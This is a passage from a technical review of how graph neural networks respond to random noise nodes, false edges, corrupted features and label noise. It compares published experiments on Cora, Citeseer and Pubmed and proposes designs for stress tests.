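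The second column suggests one reason, which is that at an inflation ratio of $r=0.1$, half of the training examples are noise nodes with random labels. This happens because only 10% of the original nodes are training nodes, while every noise node is added to the training set. On Cora-ML, the first 5% of noise nodes causes a drop of 3.4 points and the next 5% causes a further drop of 6.4. On the other two datasets, the two drops are about the same size.

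Preferential edges are clearly more harmful than random edges only on Citeseer, where the drop is 3.3 points larger at $r=0.1$. On Cora-ML they do slightly less harm, and on Pubmed the gap is under a point. The low figure for Citeseer at 2% has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so it is unreliable. Preferential attachment connects noise nodes to papers with many genuine neighbours, which dilute the noise, but those papers also pass it on to more nodes in the second layer. The two effects may roughly cancel.

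It is not entirely clear how the noise harms the GCN here. Sun and colleagues say that the noise nodes appear only in the training phase. If the nodes are gone when the GCN makes its test predictions, all the harm comes from distorted weights. But they define the attacker's objective in terms of predictions on the graph with the noise nodes included, where noise features would also reach test papers directly.

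### Do the fake features resemble real papers?

Sun and colleagues meant these features to be inconspicuous, but a comparison of vector lengths shows that they are not similar to real ones. Citeseer has 3,703 word features. A noise vector adds an independent Gaussian number with a variance of 1 to each of them, so its expected squared length is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3703}\left(\bar x_j^2+1\right) = 3703+\lVert\bar x\rVert^2$$

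where $\bar x$ is the average feature vector. Its length is therefore at least about 61. A paper that contains 30 of the words has a binary vector of length $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. Even a paper that contained every word in the vocabulary would only reach $\sqrt{3703}$, which is about 61. Nearly half of the noise vector's entries are also negative, which is impossible for a record of which words appear. A simple check on vector length would find every noise node.

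The extra length of the noise vectors matters less than its size suggests, because a trained linear classifier scores vectors along a few learned directions. Gaussian noise typically has a component of only about 1 along any fixed direction, regardless of the number of features, while the 30-word paper's component can be as large as 5.5.

During training, such odd features may even reduce the harm done by the random labels. Each noise vector is almost perpendicular to the other noise vectors and to every real paper's vector, so a model can memorise its label with small changes to the weights that barely affect anything else. Edges remove some of this protection, because a real paper connected to a noise node receives that node's vector, which the model has learned to associate with a random class. Noise nodes with plausible word lists might therefore do more harm through their labels than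 these noise nodes did, though Sun and colleagues left better features to later work.

### Smaller losses when real labels are plentiful

*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) includes a random baseline with better-scaled features. The baseline adds noise nodes equal to 5% of the graph, each with five random edges, a random label, and Gaussian features that match the mean and standard deviation of the real ones. The noise vectors are therefore about as long as the real ones, but they still have small non-zero values for nearly every word.

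They train a two-layer GCN on 90% of the original nodes, so noise makes up only about 5% of the training examples. In Sun and colleagues' tests, noise made up a third of the training examples at the same inflation ratio.

Their other baselines copy real nodes and nearly separate the parts of a noise node. The paper is about unlearning (removing a data point's influence from a trained model without retraining it), but it also reports accuracy before any removal, from three sets of five runs, one set for each unlearning method. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three sets. The average accuracies on the clean graphs are 83.9% for Cora, 73.4% for Citeseer and 82.4% for Pubmed.

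| Features | Label | Edges | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Random | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Copied from a training node | Correct | Copied | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Copied from a training node | Correct | New, mostly to unlabelled nodes | −1.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Copied from a test node | Random | Copied | −1.4 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Copied from a test node | Random | To random test nodes | −6.9 | −1.8 | −3.1 |

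Differences of half a point could be due to chance. The second row shows that making the graph 5% larger does little harm if the added nodes are consistent copies of real ones. When the added nodes have real features and correct labels but new edges, the GCN loses 1.4 points on Cora and almost nothing on the other datasets. When they have real features and copied edges but random labels, it loses 1.4 points on both Cora and Citeseer, about as much as with fully random nodes.

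The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, because the nodes with random labels are copies of test papers and those with correct labels are copies of training papers. This may explain the odd gain on Pubmed, which random labels could not produce. A copy that shares a test paper's neighbours sends that paper's own words back to it in the second layer, and Pubmed's features are nearly enough to classify its papers without any edges.

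The last row shows how much the placement of edges matters. On Cora, about 680 new edges all attach to the 270 or so test papers, which gain an average of 2.5 false neighbours each. Their average $f$ is about 39%, compared with 6% for the fully random nodes. Citeseer's test papers have an even higher $f$ because they have fewer genuine neighbours, but the GCN loses only 1.8 points there. Javaloy and colleagues found that edges contribute much less on Citeseer than on Cora, so the GCN has less accuracy to lose when false edges are added.

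Removing random noise nodes can do more harm than adding them. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes the weights so that the model fits the deleted nodes worse. Zhang and colleagues found that on Cora this lowered accuracy from 83.0% with the noise nodes present to 51.7% after their removal. Another method, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted nodes, raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.4%. Someone who finds noise nodes in a training graph should probably retrain from scratch if that is practical.

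### Noise nodes that arrive at test time

Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, add noise nodes after a GCN has finished training, so the nodes' labels have no effect. For each test node they add one, two or three noise nodes, each with the average number of edges and features. In Cora, each noise node therefore has a realistic number of randomly chosen words.

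They also test two half-random versions. The first uses features from their optimised attack and links the new nodes at random to the target or its neighbours. The second uses random features and takes the edges from the attack. Each cell gives three accuracies, for one, two and three added nodes per target, each averaged over ten runs.

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
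| Random features, random edges | 81.1%, 80.8%, 80.2% | 70.2%, 69.9%, 69.1% | 79.0%, 78.4%, 77.2% |
| Optimised features, random edges | 78.2%, 77.4%, 75.8% | 68.2%, 66.7%, 63.1% | 74.4%, 73.6%, 70.9% |
| Random features, optimised edges | 78.8%, 77.9%, 76.3% | 68.8%, 67.2%, 64.4% | 75.3%, 74.2%, 71.5% |

Adding three fully random nodes per target lowers performance by at most 1.8 points. Optimising either the features or the edges makes the drop roughly four to six times as large, and optimising the features does slightly more damage than optimising the edges on all three datasets.

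The fully random result is hard to place on the common scale because Ju and colleagues say only that the edges were random. If each noise node linked to the target, a Cora paper with four genuine neighbours would end up with 43% false ones, and a loss of 1.3 points would be impressively small. If the edges could go anywhere in the graph, most noise would never reach its target. On Pubmed, three noise nodes would have about 13 edges in total, with about a 0.4% chance that any of them landed on the target or one of its neighbours. That is hardly enough to explain a loss of 1.8 points, so probably either the edges were closer to the targets or the noise nodes for different targets accumulated in the same graph.

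### Rogue nodes: false edges on real papers

A few badly connected nodes can add noise throughout a graph. In *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018) create "rogue" nodes by picking papers from the validation set, deleting all their edges and linking each to randomly chosen papers. They use 10 to 60 rogue nodes with 100 false edges each on Cora, and 40 to 80 with 500 each on Citeseer.

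Unlike added noise nodes, rogue nodes do not change the size of the graph. They are papers that keep their real words and their true labels, which the training loss does not use. Only their edges change, with false ones replacing the genuine ones, so their former neighbours lose some evidence. GAT's usual training procedure also uses the validation set to decide when to stop, so corrupting up to 16% of that set could make it stop at a worse point.

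The noise nodes make up at most about 2.4% of the graph, but they have so many edges that the contamination is severe. On Cora, the average $f$ is about 9% with 10 noise nodes and 36% with 60. On Citeseer, it ranges from roughly 68% to 81%. The number of noise nodes is a poor measure of contamination unless the number of edges per node is also reported.

Shanthamallu and colleagues chose this test because they found that the attention weights GAT learns on clean Cora and Citeseer data are nearly uniform, even at nodes with many neighbours. GAT is therefore close to taking a plain average, which may be why it did no better than a GCN against spurious edges on Cora. It could do worse than a GCN against rogue nodes, because a GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many edges. For a node with four neighbours, a GCN gives a weight of 0.2 to a genuine neighbour with four edges but only about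 0.04 to a rogue node with 100, while uniform attention gives both 0.2. The experiment compared only versions of GAT, so it doesn't show whether a GCN has this advantage in practice.

Rogue nodes do less damage to GAT in the second layer. After one round of uniform attention, each rogue node's vector is the average of about 100 random papers, so it is nearly the same for every rogue node and favours no class. As in the theoretical case where all false neighbours share one neutral feature, these vectors dilute the genuine messages more than they push predictions toward a wrong class.

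To make the attention less uniform, the paper adds two terms to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{GAT}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{excl}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{nonunif}}$$

$$L_{\text{excl}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k,i,j}|\alpha_{ij}^k|,\qquad L_{\text{nonunif}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k,i}\left(\lVert\alpha_i^k\rVert_0-d_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, $K$ the number of attention heads, $\alpha_{ij}^k$ the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$ in head $k$, and $d_i$ the degree of node $i$. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts non-zero entries. The first term is meant to limit any one node's influence over the whole graph, and the second to stop a node from using all its neighbours.

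As printed, neither $L_{\text{excl}}$ nor $L_{\text{nonunif}}$ can change the model. Each node's attention weights sum to 1, so $L_{\text{excl}}$ is always 1. Attention weights are also never exactly zero, so the count in $L_{\text{nonunif}}$ depends only on the graph. Yet Shanthamallu and colleagues report less uniform attention and higher accuracy than with plain GAT, averaged over 20 random draws, so their code presumably used a different version of the terms. For example, penalizing the square of each node's total influence would do what they intended $L_{\text{excl}}$ to do.

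### Random features on existing nodes

Replacing the features of existing nodes with noise tests the effect of noisy features alone, since the edges and labels stay correct. *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* reports such a test for a model called AirGNN. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) uses the same set-up, which it describes as training on the clean graph and then giving standard Gaussian features to a random share of the test nodes.

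The comparison model is APPNP, the repeated-averaging model mentioned earlier, with and without the residual connection that mixes each node's own information back in. The table shows accuracy on Cora separately for nodes with random features and for test nodes with intact features.

| Test nodes with random features | Nodes counted | APPNP | APPNP without residual | AirGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
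| 5% | Random features | 16.7% | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | Intact | 77.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |
| 10% | Random features | 17.0% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| 10% | Intact | 71.2% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| 20% | Random features | 19.3% | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| 20% | Intact | 62.2% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| 30% | Random features | 17.8% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| 30% | Intact | 53.0% | 49.7% | 52.7% |

The results on intact test papers are the relevant ones for added noise nodes, because a tester shouldn't score the noise nodes. APPNP reaches 84.2% accuracy on the clean graph. Giving random features to 5% of Cora's 1,000 test papers changes only 50 papers, under 2% of the graph, but lowers accuracy on the intact test papers by about 7 points. At 30%, or about 11% of the graph, accuracy falls by 31 points. With 1,433 features, each random vector has a length of about 38, compared with 4.5 for a paper with 20 words, and repeated averaging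 spreads it widely. The test may also be harsher than adding the same number of noise nodes, because the corrupted papers stop sending their real words to their neighbours.

The residual connection helps slightly on the intact papers but greatly reduces accuracy on the corrupted ones, which APPNP classifies barely better than the 14% expected from guessing. Relying on a node's own features helps a model when edges are false, but it ruins the prediction when those features are themselves false, because the neighbours are then the better source of information.

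AirGNN tries to decide between them for each node. It looks for the output $X$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert X-X_{\text{in}}\rVert_{21}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{tr}\left(X^\top(I-\tilde A)X\right)$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ holds the input vectors, $\tilde A$ is here the normalised adjacency matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term grows when neighbours have different outputs. The first adds up how far each node has moved from its own input, and it uses the distance itself instead of its square. A node's pull towards its own input therefore stays constant however far away that input is, while its neighbours' pull grows with the disagreement. A paper with an absurd vector ends up close to its neighbours, and an ordinary paper keeps more of its own words.

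At low noise levels this gives AirGNN the best accuracy on intact papers, but its lead is gone at 30% noise. On the clean graph, its accuracy is almost the same as APPNP's. The supplement attributes the decline on noisier data to choosing $\lambda$ on the clean graph, and shows on another dataset that choosing $\lambda$ again at test time helps a great deal. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* instead changes the test graph before the trained model runs on it, and reports results as good as AirGNN's or better.

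Lapenna and De Bacco (2025), in *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?*, shuffle the entries of a node's feature vector, with a different shuffle for each node. A node that represents a paper keeps its number of words but gets the wrong ones, which makes the random features harder to distinguish from real ones. They do this to half or all of the nodes, and the task is to predict missing edges instead of labels.

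Lapenna and De Bacco found that GAT and H2GCN (a model for graphs with low homophily) were the most sensitive of the four GNNs they tested. They suggest that noisy features distort GAT's attention scores, which fits the earlier finding that feature noise reduces GAT's performance more than a GCN's. H2GCN keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours', so its sensitivity resembles the problem that APPNP's residual connection causes. The other two GNNs, both autoencoders, were generally more resilient, though not on two web-page networks with low homophily.

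The paper also finds that graphical models, which explain edges through hidden communities, are more robust to this noise than GNNs. For two of the three graphical models, this is true by design because they use only edges and ignore features, the opposite of the edge-blind baseline.

### Random labels on existing nodes

Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *EDN*, corrupt the labels but leave the features and edges intact. In the simplest version, each label has a fixed probability of changing to another class, chosen uniformly at random. They train with 172 labels per class on Cora, 250 on Citeseer and 54 on the Amazon Photo product network, and average over ten runs. The three accuracies in each cell are for 5%, 25% and 45% false labels.

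| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.7%, 76.5%, 62.3% | 73.9%, 65.6%, 52.5% | 86.8%, 84.0%, 73.5% |
| GIN | 81.0%, 79.0%, 71.0% | 71.9%, 60.1%, 42.3% | 80.2%, 50.6%, 34.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 83.1%, 70.7%, 55.3% | 76.0%, 71.0%, 59.6% | 90.6%, 81.7%, 65.9% |
| GAT | 79.5%, 70.3%, 57.5% | 76.5%, 74.6%, 70.9% | 78.2%, 63.2%, 47.8% |
| Graph Transformer | 84.4%, 75.3%, 61.2% | 76.3%, 70.2%, 58.1% | 85.6%, 74.3%, 58.8% |

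No model is reliably robust. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, GAT loses under 6 points on Citeseer but 22 on Cora. GIN does best on Cora and worst on Amazon Photo, where its results also vary widely between runs. Kumar and Hemachandra gave the models different sizes because they wanted to compare types of noise, so the table is weak evidence for ranking architectures.

Uniformly random labels are a fairly mild kind of label noise. At the highest noise level, a GCN's accuracy on Cora falls to 62.3% with random false labels, but to 50.5% if every false label points to the same neighbouring class. Random errors are spread over six wrong classes and partly cancel, whereas concentrated errors almost outnumber the correct labels.

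It also matters which nodes get one. In another version, each edge is "noisy" with probability $\rho$, and a node's label changes if any of its edges is noisy. A node with degree $d$ then has a chance of

$$1-(1-\rho)^d$$

of receiving a false label. With $\rho=0.1$, that is 10% for a node with one edge and 34% for a node with four. Kumar and Hemachandra adjusted $\rho$ so that the expected share of false labels matched the simpler version. At 45%, a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer fell to 43.9% instead of 52.5%, and on Cora to 57.1% instead of 62.3%. False labels seem to do more harm on well-connected nodes, which suggests that noise nodes with many edges may be worse training examples than noise nodes with few. Nobody in these experiments tested that directly.

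### Which part does the most harm

At test time, the scale of the random features looks decisive. Fifty papers with standard Gaussian features lowered accuracy on the intact papers in Cora by about 7 points, while three random nodes per target with a realistic number of words lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The models differed, and it is unclear where Ju and colleagues placed their edges, so the weaker result could partly reflect noise nodes that were not attached to their targets. But the gap is large, and unit Gaussian features on a word dataset are probably a much harsher test than randomly drawn words.

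In training, the share of false labels probably matters more than the new edges. At $r=0.05$, the GCN of Sun and colleagues lost between 2.8 and 4.1 points with noise in a third of its training examples, while the GCN of Zhang and colleagues lost between 0.7 and 1.5 points with noise in about a twentieth. The experiment with copied nodes supports this on Citeseer, where random labels hurt performance and new edges hardly did, but on Cora the two were equally harmful.

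A random label still seems to do less damage on a noise node than on a real paper. When half of the training examples were noise nodes, the GCN on Cora-ML lost 10 points. When 45% of real training papers had false labels, a GCN on Cora scored 22 points lower than when 5% did. False labels on real papers contradict the correct ones, whereas a model can partly ignore a label on a node whose features are unlike any paper's. The experiments also used different numbers of labels and versions of the dataset, which could account for some of the difference.

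None of these studies varies the features, labels and edges of added nodes one at a time on the same graph. Three more runs of the random baseline would do much to separate their effects. Keeping the noise nodes out of the training set would remove the effect of their labels. Copying their features from random real papers would show how much of the effect depends on implausible features. Adding labelled noise nodes without edges would leave only the false training examples. Repeating the first two runs with the noise added only after training would separate the effect of distorted weights from that of distorted messages, which the results of Sun and colleagues do not distinguish.

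## Enlarging the graph with noise nodes as a stress test

A stress test adds noise nodes in steps, perhaps until they outnumber the real ones, and tracks accuracy on the original nodes. The difficulty of the test depends on how the tester attaches the noise nodes, not just on the inflation ratio $r$. Ten noise nodes per real node, attached one way, may contaminate a graph no more than one noise node per twenty real nodes, attached another way.

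### How far published tests go

Tests well beyond $r=0.1$ seem to be rare. Sun and colleagues stopped their main comparison there to keep the fake nodes inconspicuous, but in one experiment they raised $r$ to 0.2 and gave each noise node an average of 3 to 10 edges. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of edges grew. Later attack papers stay at or below $r=0.1$. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) covers 1% to 5%, and *GANI* (2022) covers 1% to 10%.

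Papers don't always define the ratio of noise nodes in the same way. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) divides the number of noise nodes by the number of nodes in the attacked class, not in the whole graph. If that class holds a tenth of the nodes, a ratio of 0.1 enlarges the graph by only 1%.

Graph matching, the task of finding which node in one graph corresponds to each node in another, provides a larger test with random noise. *Deep Graph Matching Consensus* (2020) starts with random graphs of 50 or 100 nodes, copies each one, and adds up to 50% more nodes to the copy. Noise nodes and real nodes have the same 10% or 20% chance of an edge to any other node, so when 50% more nodes are added, a third of a real node's neighbours are false on average. The model's initial matching stage had major difficulty with this noise, but a later stage, which checks whether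 the neighbours of two matched nodes also match, made the model extremely robust.

That result may not carry over to node classification, because the matching model also has the clean graph, where a noise node can be identified by its lack of a partner. *A General Multi-Graph Matching Approach via Graduated Consistency-regularized Boosting* (2015) indicates that some graph-matching tests even use a majority of noise nodes, but the method it mentions is not a GNN. No node-classification test seems to add random noise nodes until they outnumber real ones, so the effect has to be inferred from arithmetic and from tests that reach similar contamination with fewer nodes.

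### How the attachment rule limits contamination

If each noise node attaches to $k$ of the $n$ original nodes, the average gain of $rk$ false neighbours derived earlier grows without limit.

If the tester instead draws the $k$ neighbours uniformly from all $(1+r)n$ nodes, only a share $1/(1+r)$ of the new edges reach original nodes. The average gain is

$$\frac{rk}{1+r}$$

which never exceeds $k$, however many noise nodes the tester adds. The contamination fraction $f$ therefore can't exceed $k/(d+k)$, where $d$ is the original average degree.

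Sun and colleagues use a third rule for their random baseline. They first join noise nodes to each other at about the original graph's density, which takes about $r^2nd/2$ edges. They then spend the rest of a budget of $rnd$ edges on links to original nodes. Each original node gains

$$d\left(r-\frac{r^2}{2}\right)$$

neighbours on average. They never took $r$ high enough for the squared term to matter, but this number would peak at $r=1$ and fall to zero at $r=2$, where edges between noise nodes use up the whole budget.

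With Cora-like values of $d=3.9$ and $k=4$, the rules give these contamination fractions:

| $r$ | Attached to original nodes only | Attached uniformly to all nodes | Rule of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 27% |
| 1 | 51% | 34% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 48% | Not possible |

The choice of attachment rule hardly matters in the usual range of $r$, which may be why it gets little attention in papers, but it largely determines the result when $r$ is large enough for a real stress test. With noise features as variable as real ones and a clean accuracy of 93%, the earlier formula for a single average predicts an accuracy at $r=10$ of 67% if the noise nodes attach only to original nodes and 86% if they attach uniformly. Under uniform attachment, the accuracy curve may therefore level off only because the contamination has levelled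 off. Under the rule of Sun and colleagues, accuracy might recover between $r=1$ and $r=2$, although random labels in the training set could still do harm.

A GCN's weights widen the gap in noise share between the two attachment schemes. When $r=10$ and noise nodes attach only to original nodes, a typical real paper has about 44 neighbours, while each noise node has 4. Because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges, a noise node gets about three times the weight of a genuine neighbour, and noise makes up about 96% of the paper's average. With uniform attachment, real papers and noise nodes both have between 7 and 8 edges, so the weights are nearly equal and the share of noise is about 43%, counting the paper's own vector as genuine.

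The attachment rules also differ in what a noise node passes to a paper in the second layer. A noise node attached only to original nodes passes on a mixture of information from four unrelated real papers. Under uniform attachment at $r=10$, about 95% of a noise node's neighbours are also noise, so it passes on almost no information from real papers.

### Few nodes with many edges

The number of noise nodes may be a poor measure of how heavily a graph is perturbed. In *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) enlarged Cora by only 5% but added 10,000 edges, or about 74 per noise node. If those edges were spread over the whole graph, $f$ was about 48%, the same as for $r=10$ with four edges per noise node and uniform attachment.

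These noise nodes had random features and random links, and they did great damage. Wang and colleagues tested a GCN that takes a plain average as well as the usual version:

| Dataset | Version | Clean | With random noise nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Plain average | 84% | 34% |
| Cora | Usual weights | 81% | 42% |
| Citeseer | Plain average | 76% | 49% |
| Citeseer | Usual weights | 75% | 51% |

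On Cora the usual weights reduced the loss from 50 points to 39. This fits the formula, which gives a noise node with 74 edges only about a third of the weight of a typical genuine neighbour. The advantage was much smaller on Citeseer. Wang and colleagues don't describe the scale of the random features, which could account for much of the damage.

They also varied the number of nodes and edges separately, but for an attack. Here an algorithm chose the edges and features to cause errors on 100 target papers in Citeseer, where the GCN's clean accuracy was 73%:

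| Noise nodes added | Edges per noise node | Total new edges | Accuracy on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | About 330 | 14% |
| 1% | 25 | About 830 | 6% |
| 2.5% | 10 | About 830 | 4% |
| 3% | 10 | About 990 | 1% |

Dividing the same 830 edges among two and a half times as many noise nodes changed accuracy by only two points, while adding 500 edges to the same nodes lowered it by eight. The total number of edges therefore seems to matter more than the number of nodes, although accuracy is so close to zero in every row that there is little room for larger differences. Random noise nodes, matching the third row in number and in edges per node, lowered accuracy only to 69%. An attacker can aim all 830 edges at the 100 targets, which would make about three quarters of their neighbours false, whereas the same edges spread over the whole graph give an $f$ of about 8%.

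Ju and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their optimised attack, the number of noise nodes per target mattered most, followed by the number of edges per noise node and then the number of features. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 70.8% with one noise node per target and 57.1% with three. Accuracy fell below 50% when each noise node had 2.5 times the usual number of edges. Adding features stopped strengthening the attack at 1.5 times the usual number.

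The two results are compatible. A noise node can have only one edge to a given target, so its other edges can influence that target only indirectly. If a target has four genuine neighbours, three noise nodes can raise the false share of its neighbours to 43%, but one noise node can raise it only to 20%, however many edges it has. When the targets are spread over the graph, one noise node can contaminate many of them directly, and the total number of edges matters more. The comparison by Ju and colleagues also doesn't control for the number of edges, because each extra noise node adds its own edges.

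A stress test should therefore report both quantities. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) specifies both by defining an attack as adding at most $\rho$ nodes with at most $\tau$ edges each, and so at most $\rho\tau$ new edges.

### Flat curves that have reached the floor

Accuracy normally falls as an attacker adds more noise. *PEANUT* (2026), an injection attack, became more effective with a larger budget in most cases. *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an apparent exception in models that treat message passing as a gradual flow of heat along the edges. It concludes that raising the number of noise nodes on Cora and Citeseer from 50 to 200 did not significantly affect robustness.

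The attacks were optimised against a GCN and then applied to other models at test time. One part of the study starts at 10 noise nodes, so it shows what happened before the curves flattened. The accuracies are for Citeseer under an attack called SPEIT. Beltrami is Song and colleagues' diffusion model, in which the flow slows where neighbouring vectors differ sharply. GNNGuard is a defence that removes suspicious edges.

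| Model | Clean | 10 noise nodes | 25 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 69.8% | 60.6% | 30.3% | 26.0% | 19.1% |
| APPNP | 70.8% | 68.7% | 56.1% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| Beltrami | 70.1% | – | – | 65.5% | 64.1% |
| GNNGuard | 69.7% | – | – | 69.7% | 69.4% |

GAT and APPNP had lost most of their accuracy by 50 noise nodes, so it could not fall much further. On Cora, several models scored exactly 35.82% (96 of 268 test papers classified correctly), often with no variation between runs. Most likely, these models were putting every paper in the same class. Beltrami and GNNGuard also have flat curves, but their accuracy stays high, which is evidence of robustness to this attack.

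The noise levels may also have been too severe to show how the loss grows with the amount of noise. Song and colleagues set the same limit for edges as for nodes, but do not make clear whether the edge limit applies to the whole attack or to each noise node. Fifty edges in total would leave most test papers without a false neighbour, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than 40 points. If the limit was 50 edges per noise node, the average test paper on Cora could have had more than nine false neighbours even at the lowest noise level.

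Anyone running a stress test can guard against this by starting with very little noise and marking on the plot the score for always predicting the most common class. The study optimised all these noise nodes, so it doesn't show how much random noise would have the same effect.

### Separating size from contamination

Noise nodes enlarge the graph and corrupt its neighbourhoods at the same time. Adding isolated noise nodes, which have no edges, changes only the size. In a GCN, the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$ becomes

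$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat A & 0\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, because each isolated node is joined only to itself. The rows for the original nodes are the same as before, so their predictions can't change at test time. If a GCN's score does fall in this control, the tester has probably counted the noise nodes in the score or let them into the training set. At $r=10$ on Cora, labelling every noise node would put 27,080 random labels alongside the usual 140 real ones.

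Isolated nodes can still affect models in which information travels without edges. Many graph transformers use global attention, where every node assigns a weight to every other node. If real nodes all score $s$ higher than noise nodes, the noise receives a share of

$$\frac{r}{r+e^{s}}$$

of the total weight. With $s=2$ this is 12% at $r=1$ but 57% at $r=10$, so a model that largely ignores a few noise nodes may still be swamped by many.

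Graph classification has a similar problem, because the model pools all node vectors into one. If real nodes average $m$, noise nodes average $x$, and there are $r$ noise nodes per real node, mean pooling gives $(m+rx)/(1+r)$, whether or not edges connect the real and noise nodes. Sum pooling adds every noise vector to the total, and one extreme noise node can determine the result of max pooling.

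A third route is batch normalisation, which rescales each number in a layer using the mean and variance over all the nodes in a batch. If the noise has the same mean as the real data but nine times the variance, the combined standard deviation at $r=1$ is about 2.2 times the original, so the rescaled values of real nodes shrink to less than half their usual size. This matters mainly when the model trains on the noisy graph, because batch normalisation normally uses a stored mean and variance at test time.

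Another control adds genuine nodes. The tester could hold back half of Cora's papers, then enlarge the remaining graph with either the missing papers and their real citations or the same number of noise nodes, keeping the test papers and labelled papers the same. The genuine papers may raise accuracy by adding useful evidence, so the gap between the two versions may reflect that benefit as well as harm from noise. The earlier experiment with copied nodes is a small version of this control.

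The tester can also fix the total number of new edges and vary only the number of noise nodes that share them. On Cora, if all the new edges go to original nodes, $f$ is 51% whether the tester adds one noise node per paper with four edges or four noise nodes per paper with one edge each. For a model that takes a plain average, any difference in accuracy must come from how the edges are grouped. For a GCN, the grouping also changes the weights. A noise node with one edge gets over six times the weight of one with 80, so the same $f$ can mean different amounts of noise in the average.

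The features should keep the same scale at every $r$. Guo and colleagues scale the noise they add to existing nodes by each feature's standard deviation in the training data, and the same rule would suit added nodes.

### Neighbour sampling and running cost

GraphSAGE's sampling of neighbours doesn't change the expected share of noise, but it makes the result less predictable. If a paper has 4 genuine neighbours and 40 noise neighbours, a random sample of ten contains no genuine neighbour 34% of the time, whereas a full average always includes all four.

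Wang and colleagues argue that sampling makes a model harder to attack because it resembles dropping edges at random during training. Their test on Reddit, a network of 232,965 nodes averaging about 100 neighbours each, supports this only for changes to existing edges. Changing edges lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on single target nodes from 98% to 95%, but adding noise nodes lowered it to 7%. They attribute the difference to Reddit's continuous features, which make it easier to introduce new values through a noise node. These noise nodes were also optimised, and random ones with realistic features would probably reduce accuracy much less.

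Large values of $r$ also require much more computation. As Ju and colleagues note, the computation in a graph convolution layer grows in proportion to the number of edges. With four edges per noise node, $r=10$ gives Cora about 21 times as many edges. The computation for full global attention grows with the square of the number of nodes, so it would rise by a factor of 121.

Some defences would be unable to run on the enlarged graphs. Song and colleagues found that GCN-SVD, which simplifies the adjacency matrix before training, was too computationally heavy to run on Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes. Cora at $r=10$ is larger, with 29,788 nodes. GNNGuard ran on Pubmed but not on Flickr, which has 89,250 nodes. A comparison at high $r$ may therefore leave out defences for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

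Sampling a fixed number of neighbours limits the computation per prediction, however many neighbours a node has. The tester needs predictions only for the original nodes, so much of the added graph may never be sampled.

### What research on larger graphs adds

Size generalisation is the ability of a model trained on small graphs to work on larger ones. The larger graphs are normally of the same kind and contain only real nodes, so success on them doesn't imply that a model can withstand noise nodes. The theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't imply this either, because it concerns real nodes with noisy features.

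Randomness alone does not necessarily stop a model from working on larger graphs. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a version of GIN that gives every node a new random feature each time it runs. These features serve as temporary identifiers, so the model can distinguish two separate triangles from a hexagon even when all the nodes would otherwise look the same. The model still works on graphs larger than those it trained on because the random features come from the same distribution at any graph size. Unlike noise nodes, random features do not change any node's neighbours.

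If noise nodes are added after training and attached only to original papers, however, those papers' neighbourhoods may look nothing like the ones the model was trained on. At $r=10$ on Cora, the average degree of a real paper rises from about 4 to 44. Its clustering, the share of pairs of neighbours that are joined to each other, falls almost to zero. For example, if 2 of the 6 possible pairs among a paper's four neighbours are joined, its clustering is 33%. Adding 40 noise neighbours that aren't joined to each other or to the original four reduces it to 0.2%.

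*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trains models to predict how quantities on a network change over time and examines size generalisation node by node. It finds that hubs with high degree and low clustering are especially important for performance. Adding Gaussian noise to the training data made little difference overall, but in two cases it increased the error on these hubs. This is only indirect evidence, because the task isn't node classification and the noise wasn't extra nodes. Still, it suggests recording accuracy by each original node's degree before and after the noise nodes are added, to see whether the nodes that gain the most neighbours fail first.

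## Nodes injected to do the most damage, and proofs of resistance

When an attacker chooses their features, edges or labels, injected nodes can do far more harm than the same number of random noise nodes. In some tests, one injected node with one edge makes a GNN misclassify almost any target. A certificate is a proof that no injected nodes within a stated budget can change a prediction. The certified budgets are still small, and the models that achieve them make little use of the graph.

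### The attacker's problem

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write optimised injection as a constrained problem. The attacker builds a new graph $G'$ that minimises the number of correct predictions on a set of target nodes $T$:

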